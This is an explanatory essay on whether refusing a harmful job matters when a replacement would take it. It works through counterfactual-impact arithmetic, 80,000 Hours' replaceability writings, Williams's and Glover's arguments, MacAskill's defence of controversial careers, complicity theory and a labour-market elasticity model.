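# Refusing harmful work when someone else would take the job

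## What refusing a harmful job means and how its effect is counted

Some people turn down a job, or leave one, because they think the work does harm. This report calls both choices abstention. The usual reply is that somebody else will take the job and the harm will happen anyway. This argument comes up about arms factories, oil companies and trading desks, and more recently about companies that build advanced AI systems. Its strength depends partly on facts about hiring and partly on how one counts a single worker's effect.

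Suppose a company offers an engineer a four-year job in which her work would do 100 units of harm a year. The units can be anything countable, such as injuries or tonnes of a pollutant. If she accepts, her labour will do 400 units of harm. This is her direct impact, which is the good or harm a worker's labour produces, ignoring what would have happened without her. Her counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what would happen if she did not. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, sets out this measure. If nobody else would have done the work, the two figures are the same. If an equally able engineer would have started the same day, her direct impact is still 400 units, but her counterfactual impact is zero.

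Real jobs come without such figures, and people often disagree about whether a job does harm at all. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, from 80,000 Hours, points out that every career does some harm. A doctor who practises for long enough, for example, will probably make a mistake that kills someone. The article also lists jobs that probably do serious harm, including weapons development and marketing cigarettes, but warns that any entry could easily be wrong. We can ask what a refusal achieves without settling whether the job is harmful, so this report assumes that it is, except where a disagreement about the harm comes up.

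The same reasoning lowers estimates of how much good people do in good jobs. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, someone else would probably have done many of those operations, so her counterfactual impact is smaller than 100 lives, though the example doesn't establish how much smaller. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) describes a charity worker who saves ten lives a week and whose slightly less efficient replacement would save nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. He applies the same reasoning to an engineer at a petrochemical company, who on his account makes people worse off only if her holding the job results in more carbon dioxide than her replacement holding it would.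 He acknowledges in a footnote that real replacement can be considerably more complex.

80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save?* makes a fuller estimate for British doctors. Its author, who had left clinical practice, first divided medicine's whole contribution to health by the number of doctors, which gave about 70 lives per career. He then compared countries with more and fewer doctors and estimated that one more doctor saves about seven lives in a country that already has 300 doctors per 100,000 people. Adjusting for national wealth and other influences on health roughly halved that figure, and the remaining link between doctors and health was not statistically significant. He made two more rough reductions, one for the share of the credit that belongs to nurses and other staff and one for the fixed number of medical-school places, and ended at one or two lives. Only the reduction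 for medical-school places is replacement in the strict sense, where another applicant takes the place. Most of the fall comes from diminishing returns. Existing doctors treat the most urgent cases first, and when one of them leaves, the others take over the most important of his work and drop the least important of their own.

The remark that "someone else will do it" combines several questions: whether anyone fills the post, how soon, how well the new person does the work, what the replacement and the refuser would each have done otherwise, and whether refusal might be right regardless of the other answers. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), defines replaceability as how much a role's impact would change if the next most likely candidate held it, which covers only one of these questions. For this argument, replaceability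 has to mean something wider, the degree to which others would do the same work if this person did not.

### The simplest calculation

Suppose the engineer refuses. The post stays empty for three months, during which no harm is done, and then a replacement does 90 units of harm a year for the remaining 3.75 years, or 337.5 units in total. Had she accepted, she would have done 100 units a year for four years, or 400 in total. Her refusal therefore prevents 62.5 units, about 16 per cent of her direct impact. The delay accounts for 25 of those units and the replacement's lower output for the other 37.5.

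More generally, for a post that lasts T years and does h units of harm a year, with a gap of g years before a replacement arrives who works at a fraction q of the refuser's rate:

harm prevented = h × [g + (T − g) × (1 − q)]

The result depends heavily on q. If the replacement does half as much as the engineer, her refusal prevents 212.5 units of harm, more than half of her direct impact. If he does 10 per cent more than she would have done, perhaps because he has no qualms about the work, her refusal adds 12.5 units. The three-month delay offsets the extra harm from a keener replacement only if he outdoes her by less than about 7 per cent.

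Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, expresses the result as a ratio. In the organisation's 2020 interview *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, he divided a worker's counterfactual impact by her apparent impact. A doctor who appears to save 100 lives but really adds ten has a "replaceability factor" of 10 per cent. The engineer's factor is just under 16 per cent. The name is confusing because the factor falls as a person becomes easier to replace, and Todd's interviewer remarked that it was upside down. Todd guessed that market forces alone would cut a worker's apparent impact by about half on average. He offered no data for this estimate, which the interviewer called "suspiciously convenient".

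Even a low ratio can leave a great deal of harm. If the units are deaths, 62.5 of them are reason enough to care who takes the job. In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a worker's impact is typically near zero after accounting for the replacement, and it used this idea as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. In a later article on the subject, it pointed out that "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm" and apologised.

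The calculation for the engineer is crude in other ways. It covers only one employer and ignores the job that the replacement left. It also assumes that an empty post does no harm, which often overstates how much harm refusing prevents. Jeff Kaufman's *Replaceability* (2012) describes a surgeon who retires at 47 and whose colleagues work somewhat more to keep the operating room going while the hospital looks for a successor. If the engineer's colleagues covered half of her work during the three months, the delay would prevent 12.5 units of harm instead of 25, and the refusal would prevent 50 in total.

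### Whether anyone fills the post

A quick replacement is most likely when the labour market has slack, meaning a surplus of qualified people willing to take the job at the wage offered. MacAskill thought this was typical of lucrative but controversial careers, where there are "more people who want such jobs than there are jobs". In the interview, Todd gave the example of barristers, a kind of British lawyer. He believed that the profession caps its numbers, which keeps pay and conditions unusually good and leaves far more willing people than places. In that case, one applicant dropping out would hardly change the number of barristers.

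If the labor market has no slack, the employer has to raise the pay, wait, or settle for someone less able, and some of the work may go undone. How much goes undone depends on how strongly workers and employers respond to wages, which economists measure with elasticities. A long list of applicants is poor evidence of slack because many of them may be unable to do the job.

The effect of a refusal also depends on how the employer hires. *Slot hiring vs bar hiring*, a blog post on management, describes two methods. Most employers decide how many posts they have, make an offer to the best candidate for each, and go to the next-best if that person declines. Others set a standard and hire everyone who meets it. Under this second method, called threshold hiring, a refusal may leave the employer a whole person short. Todd's example is a start-up with 50 staff that could in theory use 1,000. Until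 it reaches that size, which may take years, each person who meets the standard adds to the staff instead of taking another candidate's place. The engineer's refusal could prevent all 400 units at such a firm.

That is an upper limit, for two reasons. First, if a great many candidates clear the hiring bar, they strain managers and budgets, and the employer raises the bar. Second, Todd's start-up can grow only as fast as its managers can take on recruits. If their time is the constraint, a candidate who declines frees some of that time for the next, and the firm behaves much like an employer with a fixed number of posts.

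The similarly named threshold effect is an outcome that changes only when the number of workers or refusals passes some level, whatever method the employer uses to hire. If a project needs at least twelve engineers, a refusal that leaves it with twelve instead of thirteen does not stop it, but one that leaves it with eleven does. The value of each extra worker also varies, though more gradually, in the blog post's example of doctors in a town of 1,000 people. The town badly needs a first doctor, who can treat heart attacks and appendicitis, but gains almost nothing from a hundredth. The figure of 62.5 units is based on the assumption that harm is proportional to the amount of work, with no such jumps.

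### How good the replacement is

The replacement's 90 per cent is an invented figure, and the true one depends on how much the candidates differ in ability. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated this in a spreadsheet with randomly drawn applicants. In one version, ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, with most people near the middle. The gap between the best and second-best applicants shrank as the pool grew and settled at around 0.3 standard deviations. In the other version, ability followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, as incomes do. The gap then widened as the pool grew, because a bigger pool was more likely to contain someone exceptional. The top candidate can therefore be hard to replace even when many people apply. Some employers also told the charity that they may leave a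 post empty if their first choice turns it down.

The effect is weaker when an employer hires many people at once. In the log-normal version, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the top two, so when there are ten posts, the last person hired is only slightly better than the next applicant.

The spreadsheet cannot show which version describes a given job. Its author cited some evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex work such as medicine, but suspected, without much confidence, that research is different. He also noted that very weak and very strong people may not apply for the same post, which would narrow the gap. Employers also misjudge candidates, and when he added such errors to the model, the apparent best candidate's advantage shrank. The model concerns productivity, not harm. A more productive engineer does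 more harm only if the harm grows with her output, and a careful one might do less.

### What the two people would otherwise have done

If the replacement leaves another job, his old employer has to fill it, perhaps by hiring from a third firm, and so on down a vacancy chain. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) named the comparison of a worker with her immediate replacement the "Simple Analysis", and criticised it for leaving out the "Iteration Effect", the further replacements that follow from the first.

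The omission can reverse the result. Suppose the engineer's replacement gives up useful work that did 20 units of good a year, nobody takes it over, and one unit of good offsets one unit of harm. Over 3.75 years, the world loses 75 units of good, more than the 62.5 units of harm that her refusal prevented. Suppose instead that he leaves an equally harmful job at a rival company, where he was doing 90 units of harm a year, and the rival cannot replace him. Her refusal then prevents a further 337.5 units of harm, which brings the total back to 400.

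The effect of refusing also includes what the engineer does with her four years instead. If she takes a worthwhile job that would have stayed empty, all the good she does there counts. If she beats another applicant to it, she frees that person for other work, and *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* points out that where a skill is scarce, someone freed this way may end up in a post that would have gone unfilled. Todd's interviewer noted that when good openings are few, the person freed may have nowhere useful to go.

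### Whether refusal can be right regardless

These calculations don't settle whether the engineer may take the job. Most moral theories that look beyond consequences forbid harming someone even if the harm would happen anyway. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a hitman who is about to shoot a man, where it would still be wrong for you to shoot the victim first. In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Cholbi holds that some jobs are wrong in themselves, such as torturing people or keeping the Mafia's books, though he admits that a precise criterion is hard to find. His objection to the torturer's job doesn't depend on who else would take it. He does count replaceability when the job is a good one. In his example, a biochemist named Gina may decline to lobby for a drug that would save newborn babies, partly because the company has plenty of other qualified people to ask.

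Other reasons for refusing sound like matters of principle but concern consequences. 80,000 Hours warns in its article on harmful jobs that even a worker who would be easy to replace may damage her reputation and character by taking a harmful job, and may make such work more acceptable to other people. A complete account of her counterfactual impact would include these effects of her choice, but the figure of 62.5 units leaves them out.

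Principle and consequences conflict most when the replacement would be worse. If the engineer's replacement would do 10 per cent more harm than she would, her refusal leaves the world 12.5 units worse off, and someone who thinks she should still refuse needs a reason that does not depend on the total. Bernard Williams's chemist George faces the same problem when he hears that a more zealous man will take the weapons job if George turns it down.

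## Whether being replaceable excuses taking the job

George is a character in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism and Bernard Williams attacks it. He has just taken a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George replies that he opposes such weapons. The older man says that the laboratory will carry on whatever George decides. If George refuses, the job will certainly go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster. The older chemist wants George there partly because this man's zeal alarms him.

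The older chemist is using the replacement excuse, "if I don't do it, someone else will". In full, the argument has four steps:

1. Taking a job is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse than refusing would.
2. If I refuse this job, someone else will fill it and do at least as much harm.
3. So the outcome is no worse if I take it, and my taking it does no harm.
4. So taking it is not wrong.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover began *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) with a scientist in George's position. He pointed out that if being replaceable excused the scientist, it would also excuse a hired killer, the overseer of a gas chamber at Belsen or the chief torturer for the South African police, because somebody will always take those jobs. Few of us would accept the excuse from any of them. Yet Glover thought it very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts mainly by their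 consequences, as he was inclined to do.

### Whether a refusal leaves everything else the same

Step 2 is partly a claim about hiring, and that claim is often false. Even if someone equally harmful is certain to take the job, refusing it may have other effects.

*The replaceability effect*, an early 80,000 Hours article on investment banking, assumes for the sake of argument that banking does harm and considers a banker who would give away half of his pay. If he turned the job down, one of many eager applicants would take it. That person would probably care less about ethics and would give much less to charity. The article estimates that the highest-spending fifth of people donate about 0.4 per cent of their spending. It gives little weight to the worry that becoming a banker signals approval of banking, arguing that only "a particularly messianic figure" would influence anyone that way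 and that a banker can explain himself to his friends.

Glover took the influence on other people more seriously. A scientist who accepts weapons work raises its standing a little among the colleagues who respect him. Whoever takes the job might do the same, but the candidates would behave differently if they didn't get it. A man who wanted the job and lost it will complain about the shortage of jobs in science and do nothing to discredit weapons research. One who turned it down on principle may slightly improve the moral climate of science, because, as Glover writes, "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He can also campaign against the work without seeming hypocritical, and he is more likely than his rival to look for research that does some good.

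The work may change the worker too. Suppose George takes the job and does as little as he can without being fired. He must then deceive his employer every day, and Glover doubted that people can confine a habit of dishonesty to one part of their lives. George may also feel disgust at himself that he can't be argued out of. Glover thought this mattered because people need some self-respect to behave morally at all. MacAskill raises a related risk for altruists in lucrative careers, who may take on their colleagues' values and stop giving. He suggests that they announce their plans publicly, so that dropping them would be embarrassing, or sign a legal deed that commits them to give.

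None of these writers measured such effects, and they disagree about George. Williams doubted that George's example would sway anyone, because George is not a public figure and other chemists have probably made up their minds. Glover agreed that most people's choices attract far less notice than Bertrand Russell's would. He also conceded that the side effects might not outweigh the case for accepting if a scientist had no standing among his colleagues, a large family to support and almost no chance of another job. George is in nearly that position, but step 2 is much weaker for a well-known engineer with several offers.

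Glover thought the common reply to this excuse, "What if everyone did that?", didn't help. He followed the philosopher David Lyons, who had argued that the question must include every feature of the act that affects the outcome. For the weapons scientist, the question becomes roughly "What if every qualified biologist accepted such work whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise accept it?" Nothing would get worse, just as when one scientist accepts. Leaving out other people's behaviour gives a different answer but can be dangerous. A state that ignored how its rivals would react might disarm alone and cause its own destruction.

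### Whether equal harm means no harm

Step 3 infers "I do no harm" from "the outcome is no worse". MacAskill's 2014 paper defends that inference in detail. He argued for what he called the Strong Claim, which is that for people who mean to do good by giving money away, a well-paid but morally controversial career is often ethically preferable to a worse-paid, innocuous one. He counted a career as controversial if people typically have a strong reason to avoid it quite apart from its consequences, such as work in petrochemicals, the arms industry or some parts of finance. The claim ranks careers by how much altruistic reason there is to choose them, and doesn't imply that anyone has a duty to take a controversial one.

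MacAskill imagines Sophie, a petrochemical engineer who would earn more in that industry than anywhere else and would donate much of her pay. Carbon dioxide harms everyone in the world slightly, wherever it is emitted. So if Sophie causes no more emissions than her replacement would, her choice leaves nobody worse off and helps the people who receive her donations. She might even find ways to emit less. MacAskill argues that if the worst-off people in the world understood all this, every one of them would ask her to take the job, because they might gain from it and could not lose.

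MacAskill compares Sophie with another of Williams's characters. Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim will shoot one. That captive would have died anyway, so Jim's shot leaves nobody worse off and saves nineteen. He contrasts this with a surgeon who kills a healthy person to give her organs to five patients. The healthy person would otherwise have lived, and nearly everyone thinks the surgeon does wrong.

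The imagined poll of victims works only if Sophie would do no more harm than her replacement. MacAskill saw no reason to expect that she would do more, but employers try to hire whoever will do most for them. In the first section's example, the engineer's refusal prevented 62.5 units of harm, so accepting the job would have added that much. The people who suffered that harm would want her to accept only if her donations helped them more than the added harm hurt them, and many would receive none of the money. People not yet born, for example, will live with the carbon dioxide but may get nothing from a gift to a present-day charity.

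MacAskill's two remarks about pay also seem to conflict. He says that controversial careers pay more because fewer people want them, and later that more people want these jobs than there are jobs. Both can be true if the higher pay has attracted the extra applicants. But if employers have to pay extra to overcome people's reluctance, one more refusal may cost them money.

A worker can also change who suffers without changing the total harm. MacAskill gives the example of a trader who speculates on wheat, which he believes makes prices less stable and so harms poor people. (A commenter on a later blog post disputed this, citing Adam Smith's defence of speculation.) The trader would trade in different companies and commodities from her replacement, so her choice would harm some people who would otherwise have been safe, and they would not vote for her to take the job.

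MacAskill's defence of the trader relies on her not intending the harm, which is only a foreseen side effect of earning money to give away. If she does less damage than her replacement would, he compares her to a bystander who diverts a runaway train away from five people and towards one. Taking the job could then be preferable even if she donated nothing extra. If she does as much damage or more, he compares her to a pilot who bombs an ammunition factory to end a war early, knowing some civilians will die. Her donations must then do much more good than her trading does harm. MacAskill accepts that it would seem wrong to cause the deaths of 100 civilians to save 101 others.

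Step 3 therefore fails for the trader, because her actions made particular people worse off. MacAskill can still argue that the good done by her donations outweighs the harm, but that argument does not excuse a replaceable trader who keeps her salary. It also does not extend easily to George, because harm to the poor is a by-product of wheat trading, whereas a weapons laboratory exists to find ways to kill people or threaten to kill them.

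MacAskill uses Oskar Schindler as a counterexample to the view that working for an immoral organisation is always immoral. Schindler ran factories that made mess kits and later ammunition for the Nazis, and he used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill thinks we would admire Schindler's choice to run them even if he could instead have escaped and saved far fewer people. He argues that anyone who thinks contributing to harm always rules out a job has to explain what Schindler did right.

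That is a fair demand, but Schindler is a poor model for most employees. He controlled production, and his position let him protect particular people from murder. A junior engineer can rarely slow a project for long before somebody notices, and often she has nobody to rescue. Schindler's case shows that doing enough good in a harmful job can justify holding it. He would have had no such defence if he had run the factories at full speed and kept the money, no matter how many other industrialists were waiting to replace him.

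### Whether George must set his convictions aside

Williams objected to step 1, the assumption that only the outcome counts. He thought anyone who accepts it must also accept "negative responsibility", the view that I am just as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do. On that view, if George refuses, he is responsible for the faster research his rival carries out. Williams pointed out that the rival has plans of his own. George's refusal gives the rival an opportunity but doesn't make him take it. In the same way, if Jim refused to shoot and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying.

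Williams's deeper objection was that the utilitarian treats George's commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, to be given up whenever the total would be higher without it. People build their lives around commitments to a person, a career or a cause, and Williams gave the abolition of chemical and biological warfare as an example. Because the utilitarian's total depends on what other people plan to do, a zealous stranger's application would be enough to require George to develop the weapons he opposes. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity "in the most literal sense", because it separates him from the convictions that his actions come from.

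A utilitarian might try to reach the same verdict by counting the misery George would feel in the job. Williams thought this reply was confused. If taking the job is best, George's guilt rests on a mistake, and a consistent utilitarian should give it little weight or none.

Williams concluded that it would be wrong for George to accept. He thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, though not obviously so. He did not fully explain the difference, but he suggested it might matter that Jim's captives are real people in front of him, while the victims of George's laboratory are hypothetical or elsewhere. On this view, integrity can give way when the stakes are high enough, but Williams offered no rule for when that happens. He also admitted that his examples, especially George's, artificially exclude alternatives.

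Glover called this kind of position the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his Nobel lecture, the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn had urged people to take no part in lies, even if lies came to rule the world anyway. Someone who follows the principle can agree that an outcome is bad because of its consequences and still refuse to be the one who brings it about. Glover objected that keeping one's own hands clean usually harms other people. He retold a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel tries to pull a wicked old woman out of a burning lake with an onion, the only thing she ever gave away. When other sinners catch hold of her to escape too, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks and she falls back in.

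Glover also denied that overruling a moral feeling means losing one's integrity. Someone revolted by animal experiments may think about what they contribute to medicine and decide that his first reaction went too far. An atheist who went to church as a child may feel guilty for lying in bed on a Sunday, and he is right to ignore the guilt. These examples don't quite fit George, whose opposition to chemical weapons is a considered view. Williams also wanted people to begin by trying to understand such reactions, which leaves room for rejecting some of them. Glover's point that other people may suffer for George's integrity is harder to answer. If the rival's zeal brings a usable weapon forward by a year, people may die because George refused the job.

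Glover suspected that we confuse judging people with judging acts. If Jim said "I just can't bring myself to do it", we would see an admirable trait that was too strong in him. If he said that he had read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and felt obliged to protect his integrity, even though nineteen more people would die, we would think of the woman with the onion. On this view, we can admire a refuser's character and still think he chose wrongly.

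MacAskill grants that Williams is right about George but argues that most people considering controversial careers are not like George. Many of them have no deep commitment against finance or petrochemicals, particularly students who are still working out what they believe. Others have a commitment that depends on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for an oil company because people who work there usually make climate change worse. But if she could do more against climate change by taking the job and donating her salary, integrity requires her to revise her attitude. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

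The first of these replies implies, oddly, that the less a person has thought about the harm, the less reason her integrity gives her not to do it. The reply about mistakes depends on what the person is committed to. The campaigner is mistaken if all she wants is less carbon dioxide in the air. But if she is also committed to not helping produce it, no fact about donations shows that she is wrong. Engels's example supports only someone who actually sends the money, not a worker whose whole defence is that somebody else would have taken the job.

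### Whether taking part is wrong in itself

Some philosophers reject step 1 out of concern for the victims rather than the worker. They argue that a person can wrong someone jointly with others even if she makes no difference alone. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers two people who shoot the same man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither act by itself made him worse off, and step 1 would clear both killers. Parfit thought this absurd. He argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Someone who judges acts by their outcomes can accept this view, since it still locates the wrong in the effects of the whole set.

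Parfit's principle fits a weapons project that has more staff than it needs, where each engineer can truthfully say that the others would finish without her. It fits a single vacancy less well, because George's rival is only ready to do the work and never does it. When Parfit asked who had together caused a harm, he looked for the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. If the laboratory's directors could have prevented the harm by closing the laboratory, that group may include only them and not George.

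Complicity is responsibility for a wrong through taking part in it, whether or not one's part changed the outcome. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), bases it on a person's intention to do his share of something that a group is doing. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many airmen took part that the absence of any one of them would hardly have mattered. He holds each of them accountable for what they did together. By the same reasoning, George would share responsibility for the laboratory's weapons from the day he knowingly joined in the work, even though another applicant would have taken the job if he had refused.

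Someone who cares only about outcomes can reply that this account helps us assign blame afterwards but doesn't help anyone decide what to do. If one airman had stayed at home, he would have had no part in the bombing of Dresden, but the city would still have burned. Schindler's case is also a problem for the account, because he knowingly made ammunition for the Nazis. A defender could say that Schindler never shared their aims. But George could say the same if he took the job to slow the research down, and he would then escape much of the blame.

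Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree. A contributor's blame depends on factors such as how bad the wrong is, what she knew, and how far her contribution mattered or could have mattered. They also accept that complicity is sometimes the right choice overall, for example when aid workers feed refugees in camps that killers control. On an account like theirs, being easy to replace could reduce a worker's share of the blame without removing it. People who judge acts by their outcomes will reply that any sensible calculation of risks already counts a contribution that could have mattered. If it certainly could not have mattered, they will ask what the worker is still being blamed for. In ordinary jobs nobody can be that certain, so the two sides will often give the same advice.

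### Hitmen and "reprehensible" careers

Shooting a hitman's victim before the hitman does is a simpler example. The man loses a few seconds of life at most, yet almost everyone would say that you murdered him. If they are right, step 1 is false, at least for killing.

A defender of step 1 can point out that the hitman might have missed or lost his nerve, and that anybody willing to shoot first is dangerous to have around. Both are good consequentialist reasons to condemn the shot. If we stipulate that neither applies, the defender has to accept that the shot made nothing worse and explain our horror as a judgement of the killer's character. The defender can add that Jim's position is much the same, except that his shot saves nineteen people, and that even Williams thought Jim should probably fire. The hitman example is strong evidence that replaceability alone cannot excuse a killing, but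 weaker evidence against killing an already doomed person to save others.

It also doesn't settle which jobs are enough like shooting someone. MacAskill needs an answer because his argument excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as hit man, concentration camp guard, drug dealer and child trafficker. His practical reasons are that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to do such work, and that if she did, she would find it harder to persuade others to become philanthropists and might discredit the whole idea. He adds that, consequences aside, there are strong reasons against these careers that don't apply to merely controversial ones.

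The Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, a post on a practical ethics blog at Oxford, disputes the practical reasons for refusing terrible work. It questions whether moral sensitivity keeps people out of such work, since most people who do harm think of themselves as good. Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug lord, built houses and schools and probably saw himself as a national hero. Reputation doesn't separate acceptable jobs from terrible ones either. Bankers lost much of their good reputation in the 2008 financial crisis, while drug dealers in parts of Mexico and Colombia are admired. The post concludes that without an independent moral criterion, the argument from replaceability can justify any job.

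MacAskill's test for the petrochemical engineer adds to the difficulty. He asks whether the supposed victims would want her to take the job. A humane concentration camp guard passes this test, since prisoners would presumably prefer him to a sadistic one. MacAskill also cannot exclude the hit man simply because he intends to kill, since Jim intends to kill too and MacAskill approves of Jim. To exclude these jobs, he therefore has to rely on the reasons apart from consequences that he mentions but does not spell out.

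In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed a way to distinguish reprehensible careers from controversial ones. Reprehensible careers involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of people's rights. Controversial careers do harm only indirectly and in some circumstances, and we might blame that harm on the system more than on any one person in it. By this criterion, being replaceable could reasonably help justify working as a banker but not as a hit man.

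The post's author thought the criterion would work in most cases but that some would remain unclear. For example, if people have a right to adequate food and speculation makes some of them go hungry, it may violate their rights even though it is legal and indirect. She was also unsure that sharing the blame makes a job any less reprehensible, and described ten hitmen who each give their victim a dose of poison too small to kill alone. All ten surely have reprehensible jobs. But the example falls short as a reply to the replacement excuse, because if it takes all ten doses to kill the man, each poisoner made a difference and could have saved him by staying away. The author would need to add an eleventh dose, which would make each poisoner dispensable and turn the example into a version of Parfit's.

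The jobs that Cholbi counts as wrong in themselves include those that involve killing or severely injuring people, swindling them, violating their rights or "causing them significant harm". The last item would cover many of the careers that MacAskill calls merely controversial. Chappell's line is more useful to MacAskill, but accepting it means giving up step 1 as a general rule, because whether someone else would do the job then matters only if the kind of act involved is acceptable.

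### How 80,000 Hours withdrew its simple version

The early banking article was more careful than the simpler claim that spread, that a replaceable worker's harm doesn't count. It called its argument a rough sketch and said that nobody should take a harmful job without expecting to do something good with it. Later parts of the series were to consider what happens if everyone reasons this way, and whether there are things a person should never be party to. In 2015, 80,000 Hours disowned the simpler claim, along with the matching claim that there is little point in working for an excellent charity because someone else would do it.

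Most of 80,000 Hours' reasons were practical complications of hiring. These count against step 2 but would not help George, who knows that someone keener will take the job if he refuses. The hitman example was its only reason for thinking that harm can be wrong even when it makes no difference. Its warnings about a worker's character, reputation and example are moral considerations in a broad sense, but 80,000 Hours classed them as consequentialist. They closely resemble the side effects that Glover had described forty years earlier. The organisation had reversed its earlier view on the example that a worker sets for others.

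It still distinguished between direct and counterfactual impact. It also still thought that replaceability gave some support to earning money to donate, because few people give away 30 per cent of their income and a replacement almost certainly would not. But it now considered this a relatively weak argument for such a career, and put more weight on a donor's ability to move money to whichever cause most needs it.

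The article's author wrote in a 2012 master's thesis that the importance of replaceability was uncertain and varied from case to case, but struggled to explain this to the public. Readers confused direct impact with counterfactual impact. The full account was hard to set out, and the short version misled them. Looking back, the author thought it might have been better not to draw attention to the idea.

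Glover had faced a version of the same problem. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), lecture notes on his essay, describes the worry that if people believed acts that make no difference are permissible, they would rationalise terrible behaviour with bad arguments. Glover replied that people are not as dim as this suggests, and that someone can consistently hold a moral view while thinking it sometimes best to act on it in secret. A charity that publishes careers advice cannot act on its view in secret. The 2015 article raised the concern that the simple version had already discouraged some people from taking valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

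## How much work is lost when one worker stays away, in economic theory

In basic labour economics, when one person refuses a job, others make up only part of the work she would have done. Her absence raises pay very slightly, which attracts some other people and also leads employers to cut some posts. The fraction of her work that remains undone once the market has adjusted is the non-replacement share. It is zero if the replacement excuse is right and someone else does all of her work, and one if nobody takes her place.

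In its 2014 article on economics, 80,000 Hours used this approach to estimate how many extra jobs are created when one person joins an occupation. The same reasoning can be used to estimate how many are lost when one person stays out.

### Calculating the share

Suppose 10,000 equally able engineers work in a harmful industry for $100,000 a year each, and many firms compete to hire them. One engineer leaves on moral grounds and wouldn't come back for slightly higher pay. The market then adjusts as follows:

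1. At the old wage, firms want 10,000 engineers but only 9,999 are willing to work. The firms that are short of staff offer more, and the wage rises by a small fraction, x.
2. The higher wage attracts people from other work. How many come depends on the elasticity of supply, e_S, which is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows when the wage rises by one per cent. The industry gains 10,000 × e_S × x workers.
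3. The higher wage also makes some posts too expensive to keep. The elasticity of demand, e_D, is the percentage by which employers reduce their staff when the wage rises by one per cent, so they cut 10,000 × e_D × x posts.
4. The wage stops rising once the newcomers and the cut posts together close the gap of one worker, so that 10,000 × x × (e_S + e_D) = 1.

Only the cut posts are a lasting loss of employment. They make up e_D parts of the adjustment out of every e_S + e_D, which gives:

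non-replacement share = e_D / (e_S + e_D)

The size of the industry drops out. In a bigger industry one departure moves the wage less, but more people respond to the change.

If e_S is 2 and e_D is 0.5, the wage rises by 0.004 per cent, or $4 a year. That attracts 0.8 of a worker and removes 0.2 of a post, so the share of work lost is 0.2. If e_S is 0.5 and e_D is 1, the wage rises by about $6.67 a year, which attracts a third of a worker and removes two-thirds of a post, so the share is about 0.67. The engineer in the first section would have done 400 units of harm over four years. If equally able people immediately did the rest of her work, her refusal would prevent 80 units of harm in the first market and about 267 in the second.

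The share of the worker's labor that is lost is zero when supply is perfectly elastic, because the smallest rise in pay would attract as many workers as employers want. It is also zero when demand is perfectly inelastic, because employers then keep every post whatever the wage. The share is one when supply is fixed, because no rise in pay attracts anyone, and one half when supply and demand are equally elastic.

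A real firm can't hire 0.8 of an engineer and might not react to a $4 change at all. 80,000 Hours responds with the economist Raj Chetty's idea that people leave things as they are until the resulting loss exceeds some small amount. Most departures then change nothing, but occasionally one leads a firm to reconsider its staffing. If 1,000 departures lead firms to cut 200 posts, each departure removes 0.2 of a post on average. Someone who can't tell whether her departure will lead to a cut should use the average, though that uncertainty can matter a great deal when a whole project depends on one more worker.

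### Money and posts

Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, a blog post in circulation by 2014, uses the same ratio to work out who keeps the gains when an extra person applies for work. On his account, applicants keep e_D / (e_S + e_D) of the gains and firms keep the rest. With a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, applicants keep 20 per cent. This is a share of money, which is distinct from the 0.2 of a job that one extra worker adds in the same market.

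Confusing employers' gain from an extra worker with the amount of work she adds can lead to badly underestimating the harm she does. When demand for labor is perfectly elastic, firms gain nothing from hiring her, because they pay her everything her work is worth. But the industry still has one whole worker more, so if the harm comes from the work itself, she adds all the harm her work does.

A refusal can also cost employers money without reducing the amount of harmful work done. Suppose e_S is 2 and employers will fill every post whatever the wage. One engineer's departure then raises annual pay by $5 for each of 10,000 people, so employers pay about $50,000 more a year, which goes to the engineers who stayed.

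### What supports a figure between 0.2 and 0.8

In a comment under Kuhn's post, Benjamin Todd wrote that one more person seeking a job increases the number of jobs by 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the market, but he cited no data. The formula gives exactly this range when neither elasticity is more than four times the other, so he in effect assumes that workers and employers respond to pay about equally strongly. That's a reasonable starting guess, but it doesn't follow from the theory.

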